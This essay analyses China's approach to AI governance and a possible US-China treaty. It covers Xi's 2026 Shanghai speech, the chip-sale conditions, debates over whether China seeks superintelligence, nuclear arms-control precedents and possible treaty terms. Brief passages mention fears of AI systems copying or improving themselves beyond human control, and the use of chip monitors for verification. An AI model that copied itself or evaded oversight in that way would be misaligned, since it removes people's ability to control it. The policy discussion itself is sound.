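The fullest recent statement by China's leader is a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", but the first of his four points was about growth. He said countries should encourage open source and apply AI in old and new industries, so that every sector benefits. The second was that AI must be "secure and controllable".

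Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. These remarks are obviously aimed at American chip controls. He would presumably raise the same objections to any treaty that left the American lead in place.

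In the same speech Xi announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025 along with an action plan for global AI governance. In the plan, China called for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats, but gave more space to infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. The new organisation has a similar balance. According to *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, and its headquarters are in Shanghai. China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. These promises offer access but do not limit what anyone may build.

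This fits fairly well with what *Plan A* offers smaller countries. A Chinese government that presents itself as the champion of poorer countries could defend such terms, at home and abroad, more easily than a private deal with Washington that limited what every other country could have.

China has nevertheless agreed to talk to Washington directly. In September, a reporter asked a Foreign Ministry spokesman whether a two-country dialogue marked a shift in China's position. He answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further in October, saying the two countries should discuss rules and standards that would apply globally (Global Times, *China's top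 diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

### Two accounts of the September dialogue

China describes its AI dialogue with the United States as part of an existing trade negotiation, while the American administration presents it as new. China's Commerce Ministry says the first session took place during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration scheduled "inaugural talks" for November.

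The wording differs too. In Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson says that Beijing respects the American preference for "super intelligence". The spokesperson then politely avoids saying whether superintelligence is close, calling the advancement of AI "an ongoing process" and suggesting that the parties exchange views as it evolves.

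He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads the trade talks, is in charge on the Chinese side. A trade negotiator knows how to bargain over chips and tariffs, but a limit on AI training would affect the armed forces and the security services, and he could hardly agree to one on his own authority. Washington also put its chief trade negotiator, Bessent, in charge, so China may not be alone in seeing AI as a trade matter. All three Western works depict leaders who see AI as a question of survival, but neither government has organised its diplomacy that way.

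### Chips with conditions attached

China's reaction to an American offer of chips is better evidence of what its leaders would accept than their speeches are, because China gave something up by reacting as it did. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants, describes the offer. Washington reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, or up to about 750,000 in total. Huawei expects to make about that many of its latest chip this year. The American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing.

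Writers at Fudan University attribute the lack of chip deliveries by May to fears of tampering and hidden backdoors during the detour. Accepting the terms could also mean recognising Washington's authority over supply chain rules. They think China is willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

They are junior researchers and do not speak for the government. But if their explanation is right, a government that worries about a short stop in an American testing facility will worry far more about the permanent monitors used for verification in *AI 2027* and *Plan A*. Designing the devices jointly, which *AI 2027* proposes, would address part of this worry. China might also feel safer with monitors on chips it had made itself. Its chip industry would then make a treaty easier to accept, although it also reduces America's leverage.

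The Fudan article also responds to a Western scenario, Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May during Trump's visit to Beijing. *2028* argued that advanced chips were essential for training the best models and warned that Chinese companies could use loopholes in the controls to come within a few months of American ones. The Fudan article lists it among the signs of American pressure to tighten controls, and a caption describes it as a call to slow China's AI development. The article presents the whole American debate as one about staying dominant and stopping China from catching up. *Plan A* is far more generous, but Chinese readers who expect American scenarios to argue for containment may first look for a trap in it.

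### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers mostly want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He points to the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both promote the use of AI across the economy. China's latest five-year plan gives priority to robots and other machines that use AI.

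Company spending fits his view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan says the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to artificial general intelligence. A Chinese leader who agreed would have a good reason to compete in some other way.

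The best case for the opposite view starts with what Chinese companies say. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. In April 2023, the Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators disagree on whether this means "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI", but officials who wanted to support an ambitious laboratory could cite it.

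Modest public statements are also weak evidence of private intentions. In 1946 Mao Zedong called the atom bomb a paper tiger in an interview with an American journalist. In January 1955 he and his colleagues decided to build one, and China tested its first in 1964. A government that had decided to pursue superintelligence would have good reasons to talk publicly about using AI in hospitals and factories instead.

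The chip programme may be the strongest evidence on this side. Chan calls China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". Domestic chips took 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, and Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A government that only half believed in superintelligence might pursue such a programme, since it needs the chips for ordinary uses and could redirect them later. Chan also attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If so, that focus could change when the shortage eases.

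For now the evidence favours Chan. A secret programme on the scale of the American companies' would need enormous data centres and many chips, and a government in a hurry would probably have accepted the American conditions to get more chips. Chinese companies also still compete fiercely with each other at home, according to the Center for American Progress, whereas in *AI 2027* they have begun to share their discoveries by mid-2026. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because if events move at 65% of its predicted pace, counting from April 2025, the General Secretary's change of mind would come in early 2027.

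Chan's account is close to the General Secretary's opinions at the start of *AI 2027*. The disagreement is about whether anything will change those opinions. Fudan's writers doubt it, partly because they don't think China looks about to lose. They cite Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Chan sees a clear American lead across a wider range of tests, including long tasks that an AI carries out on its own. The ability to do such tasks matters more for automating AI research, so Chinese leaders who rely on the Arena figure could be overconfident.

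### Whose AI might get out of control?

Chinese leaders could doubt that superintelligence is near and still fear losing control of AI. Like the frightened safety researchers in *AI 2027*, some real Chinese scientists could explain the danger to them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in proposing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

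In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had joined Western companies that May in a stronger pledge not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. All these commitments are voluntary. They show that the ideas in a treaty would be familiar to Chinese developers, but not that the government would enforce them against its own companies during a race.

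The Center for American Progress suggests that the Party might care about rogue AI because it mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. But the think tank believes the Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors, because the Party thinks it has Chinese companies under control.

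If that is right, China would ask for something different from what it wants in *AI 2027*, where the General Secretary wants both sides to stop. A leader who trusts his own laboratories would want America to control American ones. State television published a similar demand before the September talks. Alongside the demand to separate security threats from competition, it also set the condition that America first prove its rules work against its own companies. It wanted Washington to investigate Anthropic and others, publish how they identify dangerous models and have third parties audit them.

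The Center for American Progress thinks America has already met much of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. The condition also supports Kokotajlo's later view that America should regulate at home first, but it doesn't specify what China would do in return. The same Chinese post mentions "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which is closer to a limit than anything in the September agreement.

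Chinese and American officials could also use the same words to mean different things. Xi and Bessent both say AI must always remain under human control. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites, has noted that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. A censor could use the phrase for a chatbot that criticises the Party, and an engineer for one that copies itself.

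### What China accepted in nuclear arms control

China has usually refused limits that would have kept it behind and accepted rules that recognised its position. In 1963 it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud. The treaty would have made it harder for China to develop a bomb, which the three countries that negotiated it already had. China exploded its first bomb the following year and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. For more than two decades it also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory.

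China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, some 27 years after its first nuclear test, as one of the five powers allowed to keep their weapons. By then it had its own interest in stopping others from acquiring them. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a bargain modelled on the same treaty, but China would join his version as one of the countries without the weapon, the position it refused to accept in the 1960s. He could answer that China could refuse then because it was able to build a bomb, and that his plan would leave it no such choice.

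China accepted a real restriction in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months after its last test. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban left China with much less data for designing new warheads. Unlike the 1963 treaty, this one set the same limit of zero tests for every country. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, but neither has announced a nuclear explosion since.

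China has resisted limits on the number of weapons. When the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia, China had roughly 300 warheads and America almost 6,000, including retired ones. Fu Cong, then China's chief arms control official, said in July 2020 that China would be happy to join the next day if America came down to the Chinese level, but that he knew it would not. China has since about doubled its arsenal. It may have had a second reason to refuse. A small nuclear force survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where everything is, so inspections are riskier for the weaker side.

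Other countries have accepted second place in a treaty. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of each of the American and British fleets, in return for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Which limits look equal?

In *AI 2027*, American companies have seven times as much AI compute as China by August 2027. A freeze would preserve that ratio, as would an agreement that each country switch off half its chips. Fu Cong's answer suggests how Chinese diplomats would respond to either proposal. A complete ban on new training would apply equally to both countries, as the test ban did. That may make the shutdown in Scher and colleagues' treaty easier for China to accept than its severity suggests, though America would give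 up more.

A common ceiling on capabilities, as in *Plan A*, is an intermediate case. Both countries could build equally capable systems, but if the ratio of chips stayed the same, America could run seven times as many copies. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably want a limit on total computing power or a right to build more data centres than America, and either would be hard to get through Congress.

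### What if Beijing isn't afraid?

The better a treaty's terms are for China, the less a scenario has to assume that Chinese leaders fear an intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they value ordinary competition at 10 if there is no explosion and at 0 if there is one, because they expect America to win it. A treaty that freezes both countries is worth 6 to them in either case. If *e* is the probability they assign to an explosion, competing is worth 10(1 − *e*), so they should sign only if *e* is above 40%. A treaty that also lets China catch up might be worth 8, which would lower the threshold to 20%.

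Leaders who put the probability at 5% would refuse both. On Chan's account, Xi and his colleagues may well be in that position. If so, they would lack the fear that drives China's offers in *AI 2027*. They might still sign a treaty that included something they wanted anyway, most obviously relief from export controls, which was Beijing's most urgent concern at the November summit. But relief would give China more computing power, so America would be giving up the chips that keep it ahead in exchange for a limit on AI.

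China would also have more to bargain with than it does in the scenarios. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* can do little except offer concessions or threaten war. In reality, China supplies minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to expire in late November, and that China could also reimpose controls on rare earths. With that leverage, China can ask for better terms whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence.

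A joint rule against the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and criminals is the limit that best fits China's record. In May, Bessent proposed starting there, and writers at Fudan University describe this spread as a shared threat that both sides can agree on because it turns attention away from their rivalry. As in 1992, China would join as one of the countries that already have the technology.

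However, China's own policy is an obstacle, because its companies let anyone download many of their best models. Xinhua puts the total at more than 10 billion downloads. Export rules cannot keep a model from terrorists once they have downloaded it. *Plan A* would ban new advanced models of this kind, so China would have to give up one of its main sources of influence abroad. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took Xi's remarks on security in July as a sign that he might restrict such models if they became dangerous. Restricting them would be much stronger evidence than any speech that China's leaders take the danger seriously, because it would hurt their own companies.
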